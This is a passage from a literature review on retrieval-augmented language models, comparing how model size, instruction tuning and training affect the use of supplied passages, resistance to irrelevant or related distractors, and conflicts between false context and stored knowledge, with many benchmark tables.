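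The net loss from ordinary retrieval at 7 billion parameters does not appear in other studies either. In *TaSR-RAG* (2026), retrieval raised Qwen2.5's average exact-match score over seven question sets from 16.3% to 21.1% at 7 billion parameters and from 20.6% to 29.7% at 72 billion. The larger model gained nearly twice as much, 9.1 points compared with 4.8, although the two had similar closed-book accuracy. Retrieval eliminated about 11% of the larger model's errors and about 6% of the smaller model's. Joren and colleagues found larger gains for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, which rose from 32.0% to 46.6% on HotpotQA and from 6.6% to 28.8% on MuSiQue.

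### Human-checked passages

Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, tested two of the same Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on passages from Natural Questions. For each query, annotators had read a Wikipedia page and marked the first paragraph that answered the query. Hagström and colleagues gave the models this paragraph and two solved examples. They also tested the models with an earlier paragraph from the same page, chosen because it seemed relevant but had not been marked as an answer.

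| Model | With the answering paragraph | With another paragraph | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 70.1% | 37.1% | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 76.2% | 47.1% | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 81.4% | 52.2% | 29.2 |
| GPT-4.1, size undisclosed | 84.2% | 53.9% | 30.3 |

The scoring was generous because it checked only whether the first word or word fragment of the reply appeared in the reference answer. For example, "July" counted as correct for "15 July". The second column is not closed-book accuracy, because an unhelpful paragraph can mislead a model and a few of these paragraphs may have contained the answer. Still, accuracy was about 30 points higher with the right paragraph at every size, so the model with 1.5 billion parameters was clearly using it.

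Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the smallest Qwen model's score more than extra size did. Given the paragraph containing the answer, the model scored 44.0% before tuning and 26 points higher after it. Among the tuned models, going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters added only 11 points. Pythia, an older model with 6.9 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, scored 52.7%, well below the smallest tuned Qwen.

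The effect of size also depended on the task. When the passage was a single sentence that stated the fact, all three tuned Qwen models scored between 97% and 100%. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, also scored in that range. Without the sentence, it answered 71.8% of the questions correctly.

In a fact-checking test, models judged claims using evidence that supported the correct verdict. The tuned Qwen models scored 47.3%, 87.8% and 97.9%, from smallest to largest. Size may not explain the whole gap, since the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 84.7%. About 81% of the claims were false, so always answering "False" would have scored almost as high as that untuned model. The smallest tuned model's low score probably reflects a tendency to reply "None", the answer it had been told to give when unsure.

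Joren and colleagues set a more precise standard for oracle passages. They call the text supplied with a question, or context, sufficient if someone could work out a plausible and definite answer from it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. For a question that combines several facts, the context must supply all the links between them. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so people can apply it without knowing the correct answer.

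Human raters labeled the contexts for 115 difficult questions and judged 54.8% of them sufficient. Given sufficient contexts, Google's Gemma 2, which has 27 billion parameters, answered 71.4% of the questions correctly. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 77.8%, GPT-4o 82.5%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 84.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.7%. Only about 63 questions had sufficient contexts, so the top three scores differ by no more than two answers. Gemma answered 25.4% of these questions wrongly and declined 3.2%, while Claude declined more often (11.1%) than it answered wrongly (3.2%).

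In larger tests, where Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each context was sufficient, Gemma's disadvantage varied widely. With sufficient contexts, Gemma scored 64.1% on HotpotQA, against GPT-4o's 71.9%, but only 23.3% on MuSiQue, against GPT-4o's 83.4%. Joren and colleagues attribute Gemma's better result on HotpotQA to the shorter text, since those prompts contained five short passages and the MuSiQue prompts contained 20. A model can therefore do nearly as well as a stronger one when reading a few passages and still fall far behind when it must find and connect facts across many.

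Size is still an imperfect predictor of reading ability in newer models. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tests how well models answer from supplied documents. GPT-5 scored 87.2% and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 85.9%, while small and medium-sized open models, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, generally scored low. A common error was missing small differences between similar documents, such as a note about extra charges that appeared in only one of three price lists.

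*GeopoliticalQA* (2026) found a smaller advantage when it gave six open models the correct passages from intelligence reports. The medium-sized models averaged 2.53 on an overall quality score and the small ones 2.35, but Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored highest on agreement with the reference answers. The reports did not support about 8% of those reference answers.

Larger models tend to read supplied passages better, but Pandey's claim that models below 7 billion parameters cannot use retrieved text effectively is unproven. The results from Flan-T5 and the smallest tuned Qwen model count strongly against it. A direct test would give Pandey's models human-checked passages and also measure their closed-book accuracy on the same questions. Until someone runs that test, Pandey's results are better evidence that a small model searching a small collection with a standard prompt can be less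 accurate than it would be without search.

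## When the retrieved passages are irrelevant

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, asked the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. The model correctly named Steve Burton without retrieval, but answered wrongly when they added a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. Unlike a passage that states a wrong answer, this one did not contradict the right answer, so the model only had to ignore it.

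Larger models might be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, because they can answer more questions without retrieval and may be better at identifying relevant text. But size doesn't guarantee this. GPT-3 lost about two-thirds of its correct answers on PopQA when the retrieved paragraph didn't contain the answer.

### Six sizes of Qwen3

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the effect of model size. Its benchmark contains 2,766 questions from 11 existing tests. Three of the tests require finding facts in documents, and three require reasoning about competition mathematics, graduate-level science or logic puzzles. Three more check for social bias and for signs of self-awareness or a survival instinct. In the last two, the model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline.

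Each question came in four versions. One had no added text, and the others had random documents, random chatbot conversations or "hard negatives", which resemble the question but do not help to answer it. The document tests already included hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. Automatic checks removed any that changed the right answer or gave it away. Most of the added texts were longer than 12,000 tokens (words or word fragments). On most tests, a question counted as solved if at least one of several sampled answers was right, so added text usually lowered the score only if it made every sampled answer wrong.

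Lee and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally lost less accuracy when given distractors, with a similar pattern for all three types. The clearest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, while the results at 14 and 32 billion were nearly identical. Lee and colleagues conclude that making a model larger is an expensive way to gain limited resistance to distractors.

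The table lists seven reasoning models from several developers, with each model's average score without distractors and the percentage by which each distractor type reduced it.

| Model | Parameters | Score without distractors | Random documents | Random conversations | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 58.4 | −23% | −20% | −44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 32.4 | −64% | −29% | −81% |
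| Qwen3 30B | 30 billion | 58.8 | −15% | −16% | −41% |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 72.0 | −15% | −24% | −30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 billion | 72.4 | −25% | −18% | −34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | undisclosed | 70.6 | −8% | −19% | −35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 77.8 | −9% | −20% | −38% |

The 81% fall is partly due to how Lee and colleagues averaged the scores. They used the harmonic mean, which can drop sharply when a single score is near zero. On the shop test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 10.2 without distractors and 0.8 with hard negatives. An ordinary average of its 11 scores would have fallen by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

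The two Qwen3 models in the table are useful to compare because they scored almost the same without distractors. The larger one lost less with every type of distractor, but the difference was only about 3 percentage points with hard negatives. The larger model also uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it is a less clear example of a large model than its name suggests. Among the four strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score without distractors and lost the most with hard negatives.

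### Separating knowledge from resistance

When the retrieved passages are useless, a model's accuracy depends on both whether it can answer without them and how much they distract it, so a raw drop in accuracy can't be attributed to either one alone.

In the retrieval balance, the rescue rate should be close to zero when a passage contains nothing useful, so accuracy falls by about the closed-book accuracy times the harm rate. Suppose a small model answers 20% of questions correctly without retrieval and loses 30% of those answers when given useless passages. Its accuracy falls by 6 points, to 14%. A large model that starts at 60% and loses only 20% of its correct answers falls by 12 points, to 48%. The large model's drop is twice as large even though it resists distraction better. Comparing final accuracies instead exaggerates its advantage in resistance, because 48% is more than three times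 14%.

A fairer test would take the questions that each model answers correctly without passages and count how many it gets wrong when given irrelevant passages. The larger model's set will include harder questions, whose answers it may recall less reliably, but researchers can correct for this by using only questions that all the models answer correctly. If a model samples its answers at random, it will also get some of these questions wrong on a second attempt without passages, so researchers can repeat the test without passages to estimate how many errors come from sampling alone.

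The Qwen3 results hold up fairly well against this objection. The larger models presumably started with more correct answers, so their smaller drops suggest that they lost a smaller share of those answers. Moreover, many of the questions tested reasoning or reading more than stored facts.

Yoran and colleagues provide a rougher comparison on 500 items from Natural Questions, where stored knowledge matters more. They gave Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters a passage retrieved for a different question. Without passages, the smaller model scored 29.6% by exact match and the larger one 38.4%. The prompts also contained six solved examples, and the researchers varied the passages that came with them. The shares lost are calculated from the paper's scores.

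| Passages in the solved examples | 13B: accuracy with a random passage | 13B: share of accuracy lost | 70B: accuracy with a random passage | 70B: share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 5% | 33.6% | 13% |
| Top-ranked | 17.2% | 42% | 28.8% | 25% |
| Low-ranked | 22.2% | 25% | 35.2% | 8% |
| Top- and low-ranked | 22.0% | 26% | 31.0% | 19% |

The larger model lost a smaller share with three of the four prompts but a larger share with the first. The choice of examples mattered at least as much as model size. Both models did worst when the examples contained top-ranked passages, probably because these examples led them to rely on whatever passage came with the question.

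### Training models to ignore useless passages

Training may help more than a few examples in the prompt. Yoran and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 1,000 items from Natural Questions, each with a top-ranked, low-ranked or random passage, chosen with equal probability. Training took no more than a few hours on one graphics processor. For comparison, they trained other copies without passages or with only top-ranked ones.

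They tested the 70-billion-parameter model without training it, using each of the four prompts above with and without a filter. The filter was a separate 407-million-parameter model that checked whether the passage supported the answer. If the passage did not, the system returned the answer the large model had given without retrieval. The table shows the 70-billion-parameter model's best score in each condition.

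| Passage given in the test | 70B, prompted | 13B, trained without passages | 13B, trained on top-ranked passages | 13B, trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 34.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Top-ranked | 42.4% | 42.8% | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| Low-ranked | 38.8% | 37.0% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| Random | 38.2% | 31.1% | 31.4% | 33.8% |

With top-ranked passages, the small model trained on the mixture beat the large one by 3.3 points. Yoran and colleagues conclude that size alone does not ensure good use of retrieved text. However, this result is weak evidence about resistance to irrelevant passages. The small model matched the large one after training without any passages, and it did slightly better after training on top-ranked passages than after training on the mixture. Much of its advantage therefore came from training on this type of question.

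In the last row, where the passages are random, the small model trained on the mixture scored 33.8%, almost the same as the 34.1% that the model trained without passages scored when it had none to read. The small model had learned to ignore useless text. The large model still scored 4.4 points higher, because the filter let it fall back on its greater knowledge.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, the filter protected the untrained small model from random passages but reduced its score with top-ranked passages from 56.0 to 39.9. The filter often rejected passages that would have helped.

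Newer models may depend less on this kind of training. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) trained several models on different selections of passages and then tested them with the top five search results. The table shows exact-match scores on TriviaQA for two models of similar size from different generations.

| Passages used in training | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
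|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.3% | 58.8% |
| Passage containing the answer | 50.3% | 58.3% |
| Top-ranked passage | 52.9% | 60.8% |
| Random choice from the search results | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 57.6% | 59.1% |

The gap between the best and worst choice of training passages shrank from 7.4 points to 2.5. Ding and colleagues conclude that elaborate training methods help less as models improve. Llama 2 probably scored 4.3% more because exact match rejects its wordy replies than because it couldn't read the passages. Training still helped the newer Llama 3 on other questions. On Natural Questions, the mixture raised its score from 30.0% to 43.3%, but passages chosen at random from the search results worked just as well.

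The two Llama models differ in generation rather than size. To compare sizes, Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. These are the exact-match scores on Natural Questions.

| Parameters | Passage containing the answer | Top-ranked passage | Random choice from results | Mixture | Best minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 3.1 |
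| 1.5 billion | 25.6% | 25.5% | 24.6% | 25.0% | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | 30.1% | 29.9% | 29.3% | 29.5% | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | 33.8% | 34.7% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 1.0 |
| 32 billion | 35.3% | 35.9% | 36.1% | 35.7% | 0.8 |
| 72 billion | 38.9% | 39.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 1.1 |

The choice of training passages mattered most for the smallest model, but its effect did not shrink further beyond 1.5 billion parameters. Models with up to 3 billion parameters did best after training on passages that contained the answer, while models with 7 billion or more did worst after training on them. Most of these differences are a point or less, so they are weak evidence of a general rule.

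The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, training helped, and the choice of training passages made only a modest difference when the search worked normally. The mixture helped Yoran and colleagues' model most when every passage was random. Ding and colleagues did not test their models in that condition, so their results don't show whether newer or larger models still need such training when a search fails completely.

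Lee and colleagues did test trained models with useless text, and their results also suggest that larger models gain less from training. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for good answers and also for picking out the useful information before answering. With hard negatives, this training raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 24.6 to 33.4, but that of a 30-billion-parameter one only from 41.6 to 44.4. Training the same models to imitate written answers instead lowered their scores to 16.7 and 27.5. Lee and colleagues think the models lost some of their earlier skills. Yoran and colleagues may have avoided this problem because they trained and tested their model on the same kind of question.

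### Random text and related text

Random passages and passages on a similar subject can have very different effects. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse. A passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse is closely related but does not answer the question.

One study tested related and random passages on 10,000 items from Natural Questions. Each prompt had the Wikipedia passage that answered the question right before the question, with other passages further up.

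| Model | Parameters | No passages | Answering passage alone | With four related passages | With four random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 4.9% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 11.2% | 56.4% | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 10.8% | 43.3% | 27.4% | 39.5% |
| MPT | 7 billion | 12.1% | 21.5% | 20.6% | 29.3% |

Related passages hurt all four models more than random ones did. Llama 2 lost 18.4 points with four related passages and 4.2 with four random ones. The smallest model, Phi-2, lost less to related passages than Llama 2 or Falcon did, but the models come from different developers and cover too narrow a range of sizes to show whether size had an effect.

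Random passages even helped in some cases. MPT gained almost 8 points from them, and adding 15 random passages to four ordinary search results raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. The researchers have no firm explanation for these gains. Order also mattered. When four random passages came between the answering passage and the question, Llama 2 scored only 31.1%.

Yoran and colleagues' analysis of errors helps explain why related text is more harmful than random text. They looked at questions that the 13-billion-parameter model answered correctly without retrieval but got wrong with it. The wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result, and 37% of the time when it was random. Related passages are more likely to contain a name or date of the right type, which the model can mistake for the answer.

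The tests by Lee and colleagues show a similar difference in newer models. On MuSiQue, random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 87.3 to 85.0, but hard negatives lowered it to 37.4. The score for gpt-oss-120b fell from 85.0 to 74.0 with random documents and to 64.3 with hard negatives. Gemini's score fell less with random text and much more with related text, so a test with only one kind could rank either model higher. Across the benchmark, models were less accurate and wrote more before answering when distractors more closely resembled the question, but longer distractors did not make them write more.

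In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems, and the models' accuracy fell sharply. Self-consistency made the drop smaller, perhaps because the distraction affected only some of the sampled chains of thought and the others outvoted them. Instructing the models to ignore irrelevant information also helped.

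### Answers that flip in both directions

All of these comparisons rely on average accuracy, in which answers that change from right to wrong can cancel out answers that change from wrong to right. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured both kinds of change in *The Illusion of Robustness*.

They used text with no meaning at all. Each model received about 10,000 tokens of invented words, made of random letters, before the question. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question without this text and 20 with it, spread over ten different texts. For question *i*, they calculated the change Δᵢ, which is the share of correct answers with the text minus the share without it. They then averaged the size of the change over all *N* questions, ignoring its direction:

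instability = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|.

They also calculated the average loss among the tenth of questions with the largest losses. Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect, because sampled answers vary by chance. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues split answers given without the text into artificial "before" and "after" groups, measured the apparent change and subtracted it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correction reduced the measured instability from 4.6 points to 2.4.

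The table shows the corrected results on MMLU-Pro. The models answered with reasoning switched off, except the last two, which used the lowest reasoning level.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Average loss in the worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
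| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, but gains on other questions kept its average unchanged. Even ten tokens of invented words changed some answers.

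The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, changes in different models had an average correlation of zero. Random noise alone does not explain this, because two halves of the same model's data had an average correlation of 0.73. Models changed more on questions where they were unsure without the text, but this uncertainty did not predict whether they would improve or get worse.

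In the knowledge test described above, comparing only questions that a model first answered correctly would reveal the harm but leave out the lucky corrections. A low starting score can also make a model look stable. GPT-4.1's instability on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, was only 1.0 point, but the model had initially answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly.

The eight models do not form a series of sizes, so comparing them cannot show whether larger models flip less often. Zhang and colleagues did find that higher accuracy does not guarantee stability. As the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 became more accurate during initial training, it also became more sensitive to irrelevant text. Later training to follow instructions made it more sensitive still, and had the same effect on two other models. Instruction training raised the accuracy of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma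 4 on MMLU from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the model's average loss in the worst tenth grew from 24.5 points to 40.7.

Written reasoning reduced the problem. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a chain of thought, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and its loss in the worst tenth fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. Lee and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, sorted them by length and found that, with hard negatives, the longer ones were less accurate. This does not necessarily conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result, because Lee and colleagues compared long and short reasoning on the same question, not answers with and without reasoning. A chain may be long because the distractor has already confused the model, in which case cutting it short would not help.

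## False statements and stray words in the context

Invented words can change a model's answer even though they state nothing. A retrieved passage can also state something false, and the model's answer then depends on whether it follows the passage or the facts stored in its parameters. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested false statements and stray words on the same models in *Better and Worse with Scale*. They found that larger models were less influenced by false statements but more influenced by stray words.

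### How much a word gains by appearing in the prompt

Before a model picks its next word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a formula converts these scores into probabilities. If one word's logit rises by 1 and another's stays the same, the odds of the first against the second grow about 2.7 times. Kukreja and colleagues measured how much a word's logit rises when the word appears earlier in the prompt:

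boost = logit with the added text − logit without it.

The measure comes from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), which named the effect contextual entrainment. The effect can be useful. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters tended to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but a preceding sentence about the language of Russia shifted it towards "Spanish".

Kukreja and colleagues used unfinished sentences covering 47 kinds of fact. They placed one of four types of text before each sentence to introduce a wrong answer.

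| Type of context | Text placed before "The capital of Germany is" | Wrong answer introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | Paris |
| Irrelevant | Dolphins are mammals. | mammals |
| Random | Telescope. | Telescope |
| False | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich |

They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and then repeated the test on Pythia. In the conference abstract, Kukreja and colleagues give Pythia's range as 14 million to 12 billion, but their detailed results cover six sizes from 410 million up. For each type of context they fitted a power law,

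boost = *a* × *N*ᵇ,

where *N* is the number of parameters. A negative exponent *b* means that the boost shrinks as models grow. The table gives the exponents with their 95% confidence intervals, and the boost in the smallest and largest models.

| Context | *b*, Cerebras-GPT | Boost, 111M to 13B | *b*, Pythia | Boost, 410M to 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | −0.33 (−0.44 to −0.22) | 9.69 to 2.30 | −0.26 (−0.27 to −0.24) | 4.85 to 2.06 |
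| Related | −0.14 (−0.16 to −0.11) | 7.06 to 3.90 | −0.09 (−0.14 to −0.03) | 4.78 to 3.69 |
| Irrelevant | +0.09 (+0.05 to +0.13) | 3.02 to 4.61 | +0.08 (+0.05 to +0.11) | 2.09 to 2.72 |
| Random | +0.22 (+0.14 to +0.30) | 0.82 to 1.97 | +0.16 (+0.09 to +0.22) | 1.68 to 2.78 |

In Cerebras-GPT, a tenfold increase in size roughly halved the boost from a false statement and raised the boost from a random word by about 65%. Kukreja and colleagues therefore describe the largest models as four times more resistant to false claims than the smallest and twice as prone to copying arbitrary words. These figures are ratios of logits, not of how often the models gave false answers or copied words. The changes in Pythia were smaller, at 2.4-fold and 1.7-fold, over a narrower range of sizes.

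The larger models were probably less likely to answer "Telescope". The next table shows the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, on average, in Cerebras-GPT. A negative number means the wrong answer had the higher average logit.

| Context | 111M, without context | 111M, with context | 13B, without context | 13B, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.97 | −5.53 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| Related | 1.62 | −4.09 | 4.93 | 4.37 |
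| Irrelevant | 6.30 | 3.33 | 10.40 | 5.96 |
| Random | 6.27 | 5.54 | 10.42 | 8.24 |

Adding a random word to the context cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 2.18 in the largest model and by only 0.73 in the smallest. The lead was still greater in the largest model because it had started much higher. When the context contained a false statement, the smallest model strongly favoured the wrong answer, while the largest still slightly favoured the right one.

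Kukreja and colleagues infer that two separate tendencies strengthen as models get larger: copying words from the prompt regardless of their meaning, and suppressing words that conflict with stored knowledge. A false or related statement triggers both, and suppression increasingly outweighs copying. A random word triggers only copying, because it contains no claim that could conflict with stored knowledge.

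The results fit this account, but the researchers measured only the models' outputs and did not look for the parts of the network responsible. Suppression may not explain the whole decline for false statements. About a third of the decline arises because the largest Cerebras-GPT model gave the wrong answer a higher logit than the smallest did even without the false statement.

### From next words to full answers

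Both families are base models, with no instruction tuning. The added text was a single word or short sentence, whereas a retrieved passage may be hundreds of words long and include reasons for its claims. The measure also covers only the next word, and a model that writes a full answer can later correct or qualify its opening words.

The effect extends to longer replies. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same collection of facts and scored whole responses. False statements lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 79.4% to 22.4%. True statements also lowered accuracy, as did showing a model its own earlier response.

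Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested whether models, including instruction-tuned ones, follow false statements in their context. They turned facts from PopQA into false statements, worded each in 19 ways, and used only facts that the model had got right beforehand. They then asked each model whether the true version held and whether the false one did. A model followed the statement if it rejected the truth and accepted the falsehood. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models generally did this less often, but the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models did it at a similarly high rate from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Instruction tuning usually reduced the rate, but it raised the rate for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 18.1 points. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were more persuasive than reports of what somebody's brother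 believes.

False worked examples may also mislead larger models more than smaller ones. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several examples that all followed a false scientific or historical rule, then asked a question about the real world. Among replies that matched either the real answer or the false rule, the share that matched the real answer fell from 27.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model to 24.1% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Over the same range, accuracy on tasks with valid examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%. Removing the misleading examples helped about four times as much as removing the statement of the false rule. The decline with size is small, but it suggests that getting better at learning from examples does not make a model better at rejecting bad ones. Current commercial models are also vulnerable. The share matching the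 real answer was 55.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and only 13.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### When resistance is a fault

All these tests count a model as successful when it sticks to its stored knowledge. That is the wrong standard if the document is right and the model is out of date. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) counted the same behaviour as a failure. They argued that a model should follow a relevant passage first, its own knowledge second and irrelevant text last.

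Researchers changed the answers in real passages to contradict what the models had learned. For example, they changed a passage to say that the Warsaw Pact's members met in Russia, rather than Hungary, to dissolve the alliance. A model passed if it answered "Russia". The researchers tested two sizes of Google's T5 and three of PaLM, from 3 to 540 billion parameters, on questions that all five models could answer without a passage. Larger models were more likely to ignore the altered passage, both before and after ordinary training on question answering. They were not clearly better at ignoring irrelevant text.

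Training data caused part of the problem. Question-answering datasets often pair a question with a retrieved passage that does not contain the answer, so a model trained on them learns to answer without the passage. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM followed only 15% of the altered passages after such training, but 52% after training on passages that more reliably supported the answers. None of those training passages contradicted the model's knowledge.

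More recent models show a similar but less regular pattern on FaithEval, a test that counts an answer as correct if it follows a passage contradicting a known fact. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 followed the passage 68.5% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 55.2% at 70 billion. Gemma 2 scored 55.7% at both 9 and 27 billion, and Cohere's Command R+ scored higher than the smaller Command R.

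These experiments use false passages because they guarantee a conflict, but in ordinary use the document is often a better source than the model's memory. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested models on documents whose contents change over time. Supplying the correct document fixed a wrong answer on 37.0% of items and made a correct answer wrong on 5.5%.

### Conflicting passages in newer models

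*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) compared GPT-4o with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 100 questions about common misconceptions. Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 49. Yigit-Sert then added three passages and counted how many of these correct answers each model lost. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama wrote the false ones.

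| Passages supplied | GPT-4o: correct answers lost | Llama 3.1 8B: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Three true | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two true, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One true, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o did better than Llama when true and false passages disagreed, but the two models did equally badly when every passage was false. The sample is small, and the largest gap, in the third row, amounts to about six of Llama's answers. The first row also suggests that much of the loss in every row may be unrelated to false claims, because Yigit-Sert selected the Wikipedia passages by an automatic search and did not check that they answered the questions. With three false passages, GPT-4o scored 19 points lower than in the first row, and Llama scored 15 points lower.

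*ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier and much larger experiment, which found the opposite effect of size when passages disagreed. Models were given one passage that supported their correct answer and one that contradicted it. Within each family, larger models switched to the false answer more often, partly because they favoured whichever passage came later. When the false passage came last, Llama 2 kept the right answer in 56.4% of cases at 7 billion parameters and 39.0% at 70 billion, counting only replies that gave one of the two answers.

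The quality of the false text may help explain why such studies disagree. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. When Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, models kept their own answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. Kukreja and colleagues used bare sentences with no supporting evidence, while Su and colleagues had a language model write the false text in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news report.

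Larger models may also respond more to signs that a text is reliable. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four sizes of Qwen3 a current calendar entry with the right meeting room and an old note with the wrong one. With a plain note, the 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the wrong room 19% of the time and the three larger models almost never did. When the researchers made the note look more credible, partly by dating it later than the calendar entry, the smallest model chose the wrong room 63% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 100%. The larger models read the dates correctly, and preferring the more recent record is often sensible. Labeling the text as notes removed the effect of the date.

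### Trading trust against doubt

A model should follow whichever is more likely to be right, its memory or the retrieved text. A dated official page should usually outweigh the model's memory of who holds an office, but an unsourced sentence should not change its answer about the capital of Germany. A test of this needs both correct and incorrect documents, because a model could pass a test with only one kind by always following the documents or always ignoring them.

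*ClashEval* (2024) measured both. The first two columns below come from its results, and the last is a calculation from them.

| Model | Followed a correct document | Kept a correct answer against a wrong document | Break-even share of correct documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 58.5% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 43.6% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0% | 38.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 32.7% | 77% |
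| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 23.7% | 60% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct documents about equally often, but Claude Opus rejected far more of the wrong ones. A model can therefore reject more wrong documents without following fewer correct ones, if it can tell them apart.

The last column depends on how reliable the documents are. Suppose that the document is right in a share *d* of conflicts and the model's stored answer is right in the rest. If the model follows a share *t* of correct documents and resists a share *s* of wrong ones, its accuracy is

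*d* × *t* + (1 − *d*) × *s*.

A reader that always repeated the document's answer would score *d*, which is higher than the model's score whenever *d* is greater than *s* / (1 − *t* + *s*). For Claude Opus, this break-even point is 86%. If a company's records are right in 95% of conflicts, even the model in the table that best separates right documents from wrong ones would score lower than this reader. On the open web, where documents may be right much less often, that model's ability to reject some of them would be useful.

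Models can also explicitly compare a document with what they already know. In one method from *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024), a model answers once from its own knowledge and once from the document, then checks the document against the facts behind its own answer before choosing between the two answers.

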